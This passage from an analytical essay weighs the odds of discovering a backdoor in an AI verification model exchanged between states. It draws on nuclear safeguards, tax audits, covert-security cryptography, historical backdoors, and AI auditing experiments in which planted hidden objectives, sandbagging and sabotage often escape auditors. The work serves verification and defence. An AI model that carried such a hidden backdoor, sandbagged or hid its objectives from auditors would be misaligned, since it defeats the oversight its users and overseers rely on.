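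The IAEA set its goals accordingly. At a typical research reactor, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies, the goal was to notice a single missing assembly, which normally holds at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, far below the significant quantity of 25 kilograms. But at a few plants that process low enriched uranium in bulk, the goal was as high as five significant quantities. The IAEA argued that safeguards were still effective there because a state would have to enrich the uranium further or irradiate it in a reactor, which would give inspectors more chances to notice. It also relied on cameras and seals to make up for the limits of measurement.

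A violator can also exploit measurement error by taking a little from many places. If the false-alarm probability α is 5 percent at each plant, taking 8 kilograms from one 400-kilogram plant triggers an alarm with probability 64 percent. Taking 2 kilograms from each of four such plants triggers at least one alarm with probability only 42 percent, and four plants with nothing missing would do so 19 percent of the time. The IAEA considered this strategy unattractive because it would require many installations and their staff to cooperate. Spreading a backdoor over many parts of a neural network doesn't require such cooperation, since one team can train the whole network.

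### What nuclear inspections are meant to deter

IAEA safeguards are meant to deter states from diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to nuclear explosives. The IAEA wrote in 1983 that states must also perceive its inspections as effective, and that the risk of detection should lead a state that wants nuclear weapons to choose another route. Such a state could leave the NPT on three months' notice, which would attract attention and possibly severe penalties, or it could build a separate set of plants outside safeguards.

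A state can be deterred in this sense without giving up the weapon. Similarly, a recipient that examines a verifier well may deter its builder from planting a backdoor, but the builder may then move its forbidden work to a laboratory that the verifier does not monitor.

The IAEA calculates detection probabilities, but its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says only that it should increase with the agency's ability to detect violations. Inspectors can estimate p from their samples and instruments, but not the gain and penalty that set the threshold.

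Governments also do not agree that deterrence is the main purpose of safeguards. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that no diversion had taken place. In another booklet, the IAEA describes itself as an "objective international auditor" and says that deterrence matters in very few cases, if any. In its 1983 account, the agency likewise expected inspections normally to confirm that a state was complying, and noted that it had not reported a single diversion in twenty years of safeguards. This record is only weak evidence that safeguards deter, since many states may never have intended to cheat.

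### Accounts and taxes

Auditors of company accounts can use the same sampling formula. Suppose a ledger lists 10,000 invoices and 100 of them are false. An auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false invoice. If only one invoice is false, the chance of finding it is 3 percent, however large the sum. An auditor can improve the odds by checking large invoices more often, because an invoice's size indicates how much harm it could do. A recipient has no comparable guide to which parts of a neural network could do the most harm.

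Tax authorities can also test whether the risk of detection changes behavior, because they can vary that risk at random. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports such an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups. The first year's audits measured how much people had evaded, and comparing the randomly assigned groups showed how audits and threats affected what people later reported.

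Evasion depended on whether a third party also reported the income. Employers and banks, for instance, may tell the tax authority what they paid someone, so a taxpayer who leaves that income out contradicts a record the authority already has. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives evasion rates between 0.2 and 0.9 percent for kinds of income that both taxpayers and third parties reported. Evasion was substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported, but modest overall because third parties also reported most income.

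Audits and letters had significant effects on self-reported income and no effect on income reported by third parties. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleven and colleagues (2010) report that letters that stated a higher audit probability had more effect. They interpret the effect of past audits as a change in beliefs, since people who had been audited thought detection more likely afterwards.

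This is better evidence for deterrence than the record of nuclear safeguards, because the comparison groups differed only by chance. It supports the role of p in the deterrence condition, including the assumption that the violator's beliefs about p affect its conduct. Support for the role of the gain is weaker. Kleven and colleagues found that higher marginal tax rates, which make hiding income more profitable, increased evasion only slightly. However, if fines rise in proportion to the tax evaded, a higher rate raises the penalty along with the gain and leaves the threshold unchanged.

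A government deciding whether to plant a backdoor differs from a taxpayer in many ways, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how a government would respond. The evasion rates also include only what the auditors found, so someone who hid income well enough to survive a thorough audit would count as honest.

The difference between third-party-reported and self-reported income may be the most useful result for verification. Third-party reports kept evasion close to zero, and the threat of an audit did not reduce it further. The builder's account of how it trained a verifier resembles self-reported income, because usually nobody outside the builder's organization has a record to compare it with. If an independent party kept a complete record of the training as it happened, the builder would have to falsify both that record and its own account, and make them agree. But the independent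 record would help only if the backdoor left a trace in it, as an unreported salary does in an employer's accounts.

### Three requirements for calculating the probability

The calculation for the casks is simple because the inspectors know how many casks there are, can recognize a broken seal, and can count everything at the end of the year. These conditions hold only in part for a trained model.

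Checking half the casks on a list gives a detection probability of one half only for casks on that list. Inspectors who sample the list have no chance of finding a secret cask kept elsewhere. In 1983, the IAEA wrote that the inspections planned for Iraq's main research reactor would have been more than adequate to detect any diversion. But the weapons program that inspectors uncovered in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War relied largely on undeclared facilities. According to the IAEA, discoveries of undeclared material and activities led it to start a program in 1993 to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct.

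Whether random sampling works for a trained model depends on what the items are. If the builder installs 100 copies of the verifier in different data centers, the copies can be listed and sampled like casks. The recipient can compare the digital fingerprint of each sampled copy with that of an agreed reference version. If one copy differs, checking 50 at random finds it with probability one half. But like a signed record, a matching fingerprint does not rule out a backdoor in the reference version itself.

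The recipient also has a complete list of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior, and can read every one. However, a backdoor can depend on how millions of ordinary-looking weights act together on a particular input. Sampling weights therefore does not find backdoors the way sampling casks finds broken seals.

The possible inputs to a language model also form a list, but it is far too long to sample. Language models read text as *tokens*, words or fragments of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the backdoor responds only to one exact sequence of ten. There are about 10⁴⁷ such sequences, so a billion random tests would have about a 10⁻³⁸ chance of finding the right one. An examiner would not test at random, and a backdoor that responds to many sequences would be easier to find. But the examiner cannot calculate how much easier without knowing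 which sequences the builder chose.

Counting fuel assemblies is not always enough in nuclear safeguards, because a state could replace one with a dummy, so inspectors also measure a sample of them. No comparable measurement exists for a neural network, so the probability of identifying a backdoor remains unknown even if the recipient examines every version.

The Neyman–Pearson test does not solve this problem. A recipient could fix α at 5 percent by scoring many models it knows to be honest for suspicious behavior and setting the alarm limit so that only 5 percent of them exceed it. To calculate β, it would also need to know how backdoored models score, and the builder can design its backdoor so that the model scores normally. A state that diverts plutonium can choose how much to take and when, but taking 8 kilograms always leaves the true balance 8 kilograms short, while no similar law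 forces a backdoor to change the score.

In the cask model, Avenhaus and Krieger assume that a count at the end of the year shows exactly what fuel is in storage. Avenhaus similarly assumes, in his model of inspections over time, that a thorough final inspection is certain to detect any violation, so the earlier inspections serve to detect violations sooner. This assumption is reasonable for casks but less so for plants that handle material in bulk, where the final inventory has measurement errors.

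A stocktaking also shows inspectors how well their earlier checks worked. If the annual count revealed an open cask that three visits had missed, they would have reason to doubt their methods. A recipient that has examined a verifier for ten years and found nothing has no such count to check its results against. It could keep every version and re-examine each one as methods improve, which might reveal an old backdoor, but no single examination would be certain to. It therefore cannot estimate p from its own record, because it would have found nothing whether the builder was honest or had hidden a backdoor well.

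## How likely a hidden backdoor is to be found

Nobody can calculate the discovery probability p for a backdoor in a neural network, but a recipient can break p down by how the backdoor might be found and look for evidence on each route. Here p covers the ten years in which the verifier is in use. The recipient might find the backdoor by examining the verifier before accepting it, or by studying how the builder made it. Someone who knows about the backdoor might talk, or someone who doesn't might come across it by accident. Better methods of analysis might expose it years later, as might traces the builder leaves when using it.

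Researchers have run experiments mainly on examination. For most of the other channels, the evidence comes from backdoors in encryption and ordinary software.

### What examination can miss

In the worst case, examining a model will not reveal its backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. For some types of model, this holds even if the examiner has every weight and all the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that, for a restricted class of deep networks, even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are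 Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples cannot have such protection against a defender who already has enough examples of the inputs that trigger it.

Kaneko's limit is little help to a recipient, because a builder controls all of training and can change more than the labels, and the recipient starts with no triggering example. However, the proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an examiner with full access apply to networks much simpler than a language model that can review code. It is not yet known whether a builder could hide an equally undetectable backdoor in a practical verifier.

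Practical methods have also struggled with large models. In 2019, the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced TrojAI, a research program on hidden backdoors. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. The other works backward to find the input that triggers the backdoor. It takes much more computing but did better as models grew. The report considers the problem unsolved for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea. It also found that models with no planted backdoor often develop flaws that work like planted triggers, which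 makes false alarms more likely and intent harder to prove.

Later tools have made some progress. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner from Microsoft reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models that had a backdoor for writing insecure code. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the scanner offers no formal guarantee. It relies on the model reproducing fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this premise on a different backdoor, in which only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

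### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. Because the organizers know what was planted, they can count how often it is missed, which the recipient of a real verifier cannot do.

In early 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of four auditing teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

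Human auditors can play such a game only once, so Anthropic built an AI agent that could play it repeatedly. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that the agent's success rate under realistic conditions was 13 percent for a single run and 42 percent when the findings of many runs were combined. Success depended mainly on tools for searching the training data and interpreting the model's internal workings. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

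A verifier with a backdoor underperforms when its builder wants it to. Researchers call the deliberate concealment of ability *sandbagging*, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three honest ones that could have odd habits that might mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. They then had another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly, which is still fewer than coin tosses would get on average. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to estimate a detection rate.

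Auditors do much better against models that don't hide their faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign models. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Some of its roughly 2,100 transcripts of test conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost that evidence when it averaged and summarized the results.

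*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses at each model's behavior, succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only converse with the model, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. Success varied widely with the training method, averaging 51.3 percent across all tools for the models that were easiest to audit and 22.2 percent for the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain conversation.

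Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behavior, so these rates don't measure false alarms. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) reports a small test that included a clean model. An AI auditor had to judge whether a model followed a hidden rule. It answered yes in all ten runs on the backdoored model and in nine of ten on the clean one. If a recipient initially thought a backdoor 30 percent likely, a yes from this auditor would raise the probability only to about 32 percent. The auditor could tell the models apart when it had to name the trigger, because it could compare their behavior in different settings.

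These planted faults are probably easier to find than a cryptographic backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models received narrow additional training, which tends to change a small, readable part of a model's internals. Many of the behaviors also appear in ordinary conversation, whereas a cryptographic backdoor can stay inactive until it receives an input that only its builder can produce. The investigators in *AuditBench* could also assume that there was something to find. Most importantly, the people who planted these faults had no mathematical guarantee that a search would fail.

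The experiments may also understate how often a determined recipient would find a backdoor. The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the human auditors worked for hours or weeks. A state could use much stronger models and spend years. But the builder would prepare for that, and could test its backdoor against every published method before delivery. A recipient should therefore assume that examination is unlikely to find a skilled builder's backdoor. The example below uses a success rate of 2 percent, which is a judgment rather than a measurement.

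### Studying how the builder made the verifier

A recipient is more likely to find a backdoor if it can follow the model's training than if it sees only the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning a model from outside never exposed a planted loyalty to one politician unless the auditors already knew which politician it was. Checking the training data did pick out planted examples. A recipient of a rival's model at least knows whom a backdoor would serve, but the rival may withhold the training data or provide a copy with the planted examples removed.

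Even the true training data would not always reveal a backdoor, since one of the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues holds even when the examiner sees all of it. They discuss a remedy that does not depend on finding the backdoor, in which the builder proves mathematically that it carried out an agreed training procedure correctly, including the random choices. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method is also much harder to apply to a builder that supplies expertise than to one that supplies only computing power. A state that accepts a rival's verifier because the rival builds better models is relying on the rival's expertise, so it faces the harder case.

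### Three backdoors that came to light

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and rigged many of its machines so they could read the customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation, drawing on internal histories that the two services had written. The Swiss parliament then held an inquiry, but no country publicly sanctioned the United States or Germany.

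Customers had suspected the machines long before. In 1986, President Ronald Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages as proof that Libya had ordered a bombing in West Berlin, which gave other customers reason to doubt their own machines. In 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing of the arrangement. Press reports over the next few years led several countries to suspend or cancel contracts. Iran soon resumed buying, and the operation continued for about two more decades despite these correct suspicions.

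Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating random numbers for encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a standard in 2006. A year later, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the standard could hold a secret key for predicting the numbers. They could not tell whether anyone held such a key, and NIST kept the method in the standard. In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had planted the weakness, based on documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. NIST advised against the method only after this report, and later removed it from the standard. The NSA has not acknowledged planting a backdoor.

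Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could give its owner control of other people's servers. About five weeks later, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings. The backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and their developers withdrew it within days. Many security researchers suspect that a state was responsible, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and nobody has been punished.

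Scrutinizing the build process might have caught this backdoor earlier. Part of the malicious code was in the packages Jia Tan released but not in the project's public source code, so comparing the two would have revealed a difference. Freund instead found the backdoor by accident. No customer in any of the three cases discovered the backdoor through a routine check before adopting the product.

Leaks are especially important for a verifier because an engineer who helped plant a backdoor in the model can reveal it even if no test would find it. The builder's main defense is to tell few people. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance per year of revealing the secret. The chance that it comes out within ten years is then 26 percent if 30 people know and 5 percent if only five do. The Crypto AG case suggests that states can keep such secrets for a long time.

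### Later analysis and traces of use

A backdoor that passes examination at delivery may still be found with methods developed over the next ten years. This is a real risk for the builder, which cannot test its work against those methods in advance. AI auditors are likely to improve as the models behind them do. But a cryptographic backdoor that has been proven undetectable stays hidden from every efficient test as long as the proof's mathematical assumptions hold, even if auditing software improves.

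The builder creates new evidence each time it uses the backdoor, because the verifier receives a triggering input and approves something it should have reported. A recipient that keeps complete records could return to them if a spy or defector later revealed the violation. It could also monitor the verifier's internal activity while the verifier works. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, almost perfectly separated the coding questions that triggered a planted backdoor from those that did not. Training the probe did not require knowing the trigger.

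A probe of this kind detects a backdoor only when it acts, so it cannot find one that stays idle during the inspection. Probes can also be wrong. In the sandbagging game, some honest models had harmless habits that caused false alarms in the auditors' probes. If the verifier runs inside the builder's laboratories, the builder may not let the recipient record secret code or the model's reactions to it.

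### The cases nobody knows about

The three historical cases do not show that backdoors are usually found, because a list of known backdoors contains only discovered ones. This is *selection bias*. If three backdoors had been found, the discovery probability would be about 20 percent if states had planted 15 comparable ones, and about 1 percent if they had planted 300. The public record would look the same in both cases, but the first figure is twice the 10 percent threshold of the running example and the second is a tenth of it.

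The known backdoors are also unlikely to be typical of those that haven't been found. The XZ Utils backdoor was noticed because it slowed down logins, and a better-made one might have gone unnoticed. Averages of how long backdoors stayed hidden are misleading because they omit those that are still hidden.

Some discoveries are also missing from the record, because a government that finds a backdoor in its equipment may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or to feed the eavesdropper false information. A victim is therefore more likely to find a backdoor than the public is to hear of it. But a secret discovery does not lead to open punishment, so it adds to deterrence only if the builder expects some other loss from it.

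The record does show that each of several channels can work. It cannot supply a value for p.

### Combining the channels

Small chances add up over the life of a verifier. Suppose a backdoor has a 2 percent chance of discovery at the examination before acceptance, and a 2 percent chance in each of the ten years that follow, through leaks, accidents, new methods and traces of use together. If these eleven chances are independent, the backdoor survives all of them with probability 0.98¹¹, or about 80 percent. The discovery probability is

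1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 20 percent,

which is twice the threshold in the running example. This figure treats a discovery in the tenth year like one in the first, although by then the builder may already have what it wanted.

The next table gives the result for other values, always with the same chance at the examination as in each year of use.

| Chance at each opportunity | Examination only | Examination and 5 years | Examination and 10 years |
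|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 10.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 26% | 43% |

With a 1 percent chance at each opportunity, ten years are barely enough to deter the builder. With 0.5 percent, they are not enough.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the eleven opportunities are independent. At one extreme, if a backdoor that escapes one opportunity is certain to escape all the others, the eleven chances amount to one and the probability of discovery is only 2 percent. At the other extreme, if at most one of the eleven could ever succeed, the probability is 22 percent.

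A more realistic case lies between these. Suppose one backdoor in ten is badly hidden and has a 20 percent chance of discovery at each opportunity, while the other nine are so well hidden that nobody ever finds them. The average chance per opportunity is still 2 percent. Over eleven opportunities, the badly hidden backdoor has a 91 percent chance of discovery, so the average chance across all ten is 9 percent, just below the threshold. But the builder also decides how well to hide its backdoor, and if it can reliably make the better kind, its chance of discovery is zero, whatever the average.

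Anthropic's auditing agent may show the same effect. If its runs had been independent, four of them would have had a 43 percent chance of including at least one success, but combining many runs succeeded only 42 percent of the time. Anthropic reports that the agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, so different runs may often have made the same mistake, though the combining step may also have discarded some correct answers.

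The technical channels depend most on one another, since a backdoor designed to evade examination will probably also evade many later tests. Leaks depend on people and are largely independent of the technical channels. If the technical channels never find the backdoor and leaks have a 1 percent chance of exposing it each year, the chance that it is found within ten years is still 9.6 percent. A recipient that wants to raise p may therefore gain more from protecting and rewarding defectors than from repeating similar tests.

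### One backdoor in many copies

If a builder delivers the same verifier to several recipients, with the same backdoor in every copy, any recipient who finds the backdoor exposes all the copies. If each of five recipients has an independent 20 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

That figure is too optimistic, because the five chances would not be independent. Running the same test on five identical copies gives the same answer five times, and having more customers does not increase the number of people who know the secret. More copies mainly make it more likely that someone finds the backdoor by accident or that it leaves traces, since more people use the verifier in more settings. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because he happened to be using one of the many systems that contained it. But Crypto AG's many customers did not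 end its operation early.

The builder's gain may also grow with the number of copies. If a backdoor is worth 10 against each of five recipients and the penalty remains 90, the threshold rises to 50/140, or 36 percent. If each of the five imposes a penalty of 90, the total penalty rises to 450 and the threshold stays at 10 percent. A shared verifier therefore favors deterrence most when the recipients have agreed in advance to act together and to use different examination methods.

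The builder could reduce its exposure by putting the backdoor into only one copy, but the recipients could then catch it by comparing fingerprints.

### Whose estimate counts

The deterrence condition describes the builder's decision, so p should be the builder's own estimate of the chance of discovery. A true chance of 40 percent will not deter a builder that believes it is 1 percent. The makers of the XZ Utils backdoor spent more than two years on it, and it was discovered about five weeks after release, so they had probably expected a lower chance of discovery.

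A builder can be deterred even if it is unsure of p. Its expected payoff changes by the same amount for every percentage point of p, so a risk-neutral builder can decide using only its average estimate of p. Suppose it thinks p is probably 1 percent, but sees a 30 percent chance that a new method of analysis or a defector will raise it to 40 percent. Its average estimate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40, or 12.7 percent. Planting the backdoor then has an expected payoff of −2.7, so the builder is better off being honest even though it thinks discovery is unlikely.

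The recipient has to guess at the builder's estimate of how likely the backdoor is to be found, and the builder knows things that the recipient does not. It knows how it would hide the backdoor and has tested it against published detection methods. If its intelligence services have planted backdoors before, they also know how many have stayed hidden, so they avoid the public's selection bias. This experience could make the builder much more confident that a backdoor will go undetected than the three famous cases would suggest. But the builder may not know about victims that found a backdoor and kept quiet, and it cannot be sure which detection methods the recipient has or which of its own people will talk.

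The recipient can use these uncertainties to influence what the builder believes, for instance by publishing how often it finds planted faults and by offering protection to defectors. Announcing a higher risk of detection worked on Danish taxpayers, but a government with its own experts will believe such an announcement only if the recipient could plausibly have the ability it claims.

If the recipient knows only that the builder's estimate is between 2 and 22 percent, the penalty in the running example may or may not deter the builder. To deter a builder whose estimate is 2 percent, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the gain, which in the example means above 490 instead of 90. No penalty will deter a builder that is certain its backdoor will never be found, because its estimate is zero.

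## Catching a cheater and proving it

A recipient that finds a backdoor can stop using the verifier, which ends the builder's gain. To punish the builder, the recipient usually needs allies, and they will ask whether the builder planted the fault on purpose. The running example has so far treated discovery and proof as one event. Cryptographers separated the two when they designed protocols in which fear of exposure keeps participants honest.

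### Covert security

Parties that distrust each other sometimes need to compute a joint result from private data without revealing the data. For example, two companies might want to count their shared customers without exchanging customer lists. Protocols for such tasks traditionally assume one of two kinds of participant. A *semi-honest* participant follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a *malicious* one may do anything. Protecting against malicious participants makes a protocol much slower.

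*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposed an intermediate standard. Under *covert security*, cheating may succeed, but the honest parties catch it with at least a fixed probability ε. The standard was meant for settings such as business, politics and diplomacy, where participants might cheat if they could get away with it but could not bear the embarrassment of exposure. Aumann and Lindell call ε the deterrence factor, and it corresponds to the discovery probability p. A protocol designer can choose ε and prove that it holds against every feasible way of cheating, whereas the recipient of a verifier has to estimate p.

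Aumann and Lindell require the probability of catching a participant to be at least ε times the probability that it cheats successfully. They rejected a simpler definition that would require the honest parties to catch every cheater with probability ε. That is impossible if a participant cheats in only one run out of 100, because it does nothing wrong in the other 99. They also rejected a definition that would cover only cheaters whose messages no efficient test could tell from honest ones. A test that can tell them apart may exist without the honest parties having it, and if the protocol included the test, a cheater could study it and find a way around it. A recipient searching for a backdoor has the same difficulty.

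The definition has three versions, from weakest to strongest, which differ in whether a cheater can wait to see what is at stake and whether it keeps its gains if the others catch it. For example, suppose the builder's average gain of 10 comes from having little to hide nine times out of ten, when cheating gains 2, and a major breach to hide one time in ten, when cheating gains 82. The penalty remains 90.

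| Version | Can the cheater see the stakes first? | Does a caught cheater keep the gain? | Probability of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation | Yes | Possibly | above 91% if it does |
| Explicit cheat | No | Yes | above 11% |
| Strong explicit cheat | No | No | above 10% |

A cheater that knows how much it would gain from each breach will wait for the major one, so the penalty has to outweigh a gain of 82 instead of the average gain of 10. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, it would stay honest in the minor cases and cheat in the major one.

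A backdoor gives its builder this freedom to wait. The builder can leave it idle for years and use it only for a breach that is worth the risk, so monitoring the verifier during use may deter minor breaches and miss the important one. Examining the verifier before accepting it is better in this respect, because the builder has to plant the backdoor before knowing what it will later want to hide.

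### Opening copies at random

Aumann and Lindell build on a protocol in which one party encodes the agreed computation as a *garbled circuit*, an encrypted version that the other party can run but not read. The party that makes the circuit could encode a different computation, so it has to send two circuits. The receiver picks one at random, demands the keys that open it, checks it, and then uses the other. If one of the two is wrong, the receiver opens it half the time, so ε is 1/2.

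With n circuits, the receiver opens all but one. A cheater that corrupts a single circuit escapes only if the receiver happens to leave that one closed, which has probability 1/n. Corrupting two or more makes discovery certain. The deterrence factor is therefore

ε = 1 − 1/n,

which is 9/10 for ten circuits. The cost rises in proportion to n, and going from ten circuits to 100 raises ε only from 90 to 99 percent.

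The maker must deliver all the circuits before it learns which ones the receiver will ask it to open, and a refusal to open a circuit has to count as cheating. Otherwise a maker that sent one bad circuit out of two could quit whenever the receiver asked to open the bad one, and it would succeed half the time without being caught. An honest maker's computer might crash at that moment, but Aumann and Lindell reply that it can save its state to disk and resume, so an irreversible crash then would be highly suspicious.

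Suppose a builder delivers ten verifiers, one of them corrupted, and the recipient takes nine apart and uses the tenth. If taking a verifier apart always revealed a backdoor, p would be 90 percent, nine times the threshold in the running example. But the success rate of an examination was only 2 percent in the previous section, so p is 0.9 × 2 percent, or 1.8 percent. The builder could also put the same kind of backdoor into all ten, so that the recipient is sure to use a corrupted one. Nine independent examinations would have a 17 percent chance of finding the backdoor, but if they use the same methods and all succeed or fail together, p is still 2 percent. If an examination cannot reveal the backdoor, p is zero however many copies the recipient opens.

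Opening a garbled circuit can reveal cheating because the keys let the receiver compare the circuit with the computation both sides agreed on. The recipient of a neural network can already read every weight, but has no correct version to compare them with.

The recipient could instead check the training. The two states would agree on the code, the data and a way of drawing random numbers, and the builder would train ten models. The recipient would then choose nine and repeat their training to see whether it got the same weights. This would expose a builder that had departed from the agreed procedure in any of those nine runs, but it would take 19 training runs to produce one usable verifier. It would also miss a backdoor hidden in the agreed code or data.

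Repeating short stretches of training would be cheaper than repeating all of it. Suppose the builder saves the weights at regular intervals, dividing the training into 100 stretches, and commits to these records before the recipient chooses which stretches to repeat. Repeating 20 of them gives a 20 percent chance of catching a departure in any one stretch, at a fifth of the cost of training. However, the builder would have to disclose its training methods, which a state with a lead in AI may refuse to do. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the recipient would have to tolerate small discrepancies, and the builder might be able to hide a change among them.

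### Evidence that a third party can check

Covert security also requires *detection accuracy*, meaning the honest parties almost never accuse a participant that followed the protocol. Aumann and Lindell consider this crucial because a cheater could otherwise blame any accusation on a malfunction.

Even an accurate accusation may not convince anyone else. In *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), Asharov and Orlandi pointed out that if Bob catches Alice cheating, a judge cannot tell whether she really cheated or Bob made up the messages to ruin her reputation. This matters most when Alice is a powerful company and Bob is an ordinary citizen whom nobody will believe without proof. They therefore added *public verifiability*, which means that an honest party who detects cheating also obtains a certificate that anybody can check. The certificate must identify the cheater, and nobody should be able to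 forge one against an honest party.

Asharov and Orlandi derive the value of ε that makes honesty the better choice, and their formula is the deterrence condition in different notation. Suppose a builder stands to gain 10 by cheating, and loses 10 if only its rival finds out but 90 if everyone does. Without a certificate, the probability of discovery has to exceed 50 percent, so random opening needs three copies. With a certificate, the probability has to exceed only 10 percent, so two copies are enough.

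Signing every message does not guarantee such evidence, because a cheater can stop sending messages when it sees that the next one would incriminate it. The other party would then be suspicious but would have nothing to show a judge. Asharov and Orlandi solve this with *signed oblivious transfer*. The sender supplies signed answers to every possible challenge, and the receiver obtains the answer to one challenge without the sender learning which. The sender therefore has to decide whether to risk exposure before it knows what the receiver will check. Their protocol is only slightly less efficient than one without certificates.

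In earlier protocols, the judge had to repeat the entire computation to check such evidence. In *Financially Backed Covert Security*, Faust, Hazay and colleagues have the parties sign commitments to their intermediate states, so the judge can settle a dispute by recomputing a single step. They also note that public exposure does little to deter a cheater who can return under a new name, and they require each party to pay a deposit, which it loses if it is proved to have cheated. Individuals such as "Jia Tan", who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, can escape exposure by changing names, but states can't.

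### Proof for a trained model

For a backdoored verifier, the obvious certificate of cheating is the input that triggers the backdoor. The recipient could show a third party that the verifier flags a piece of forbidden code, then add the trigger and show that the verifier approves it. Anyone with a copy of the verifier could repeat the demonstration. The builder would have to sign the verifier's fingerprint at delivery. Otherwise, the builder could claim that the recipient had tampered with the verifier.

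A working trigger does not meet Asharov and Orlandi's requirements, because a dishonest recipient could use one to frame an honest builder. Someone who has a model's weights can often find an input that makes the model err, and could present it as a planted trigger. The TrojAI program found that models without a planted backdoor often have flaws that work the same way. The recipient therefore needs evidence that the builder knew about the trigger first. The recipient might find the trigger in the builder's training records, or in forbidden code that the builder submitted and the verifier approved.

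Signed training records could provide stronger evidence. If the builder commits to the weights at each checkpoint, as in the scheme of Faust and colleagues, a third party can rerun the disputed stretch of training and check whether the result matches. A mismatch would show that the builder did not train the model as declared. The treaty could make this a violation in itself, so the recipient would not have to prove why the builder did it.

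The builder may object that third parties would see its secret methods. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, but such proofs can take too much computing when the statement is complicated. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Protocols with PVC Security*, try to reduce the computing needed by accepting publicly verifiable covert security in place of a stronger guarantee. A statement about how a large model was trained would be very complicated, so even a much more efficient method might still take too much computing.

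The remaining evidence is documents and witnesses. The public learned about Crypto AG and the NSA's role in Dual_EC_DRBG from such evidence. Leaked plans can show intent more directly than any test of a model, but the builder can call them forgeries, and third parties have to judge whether the documents are authentic.

### Mistakes, intruders and backdoors

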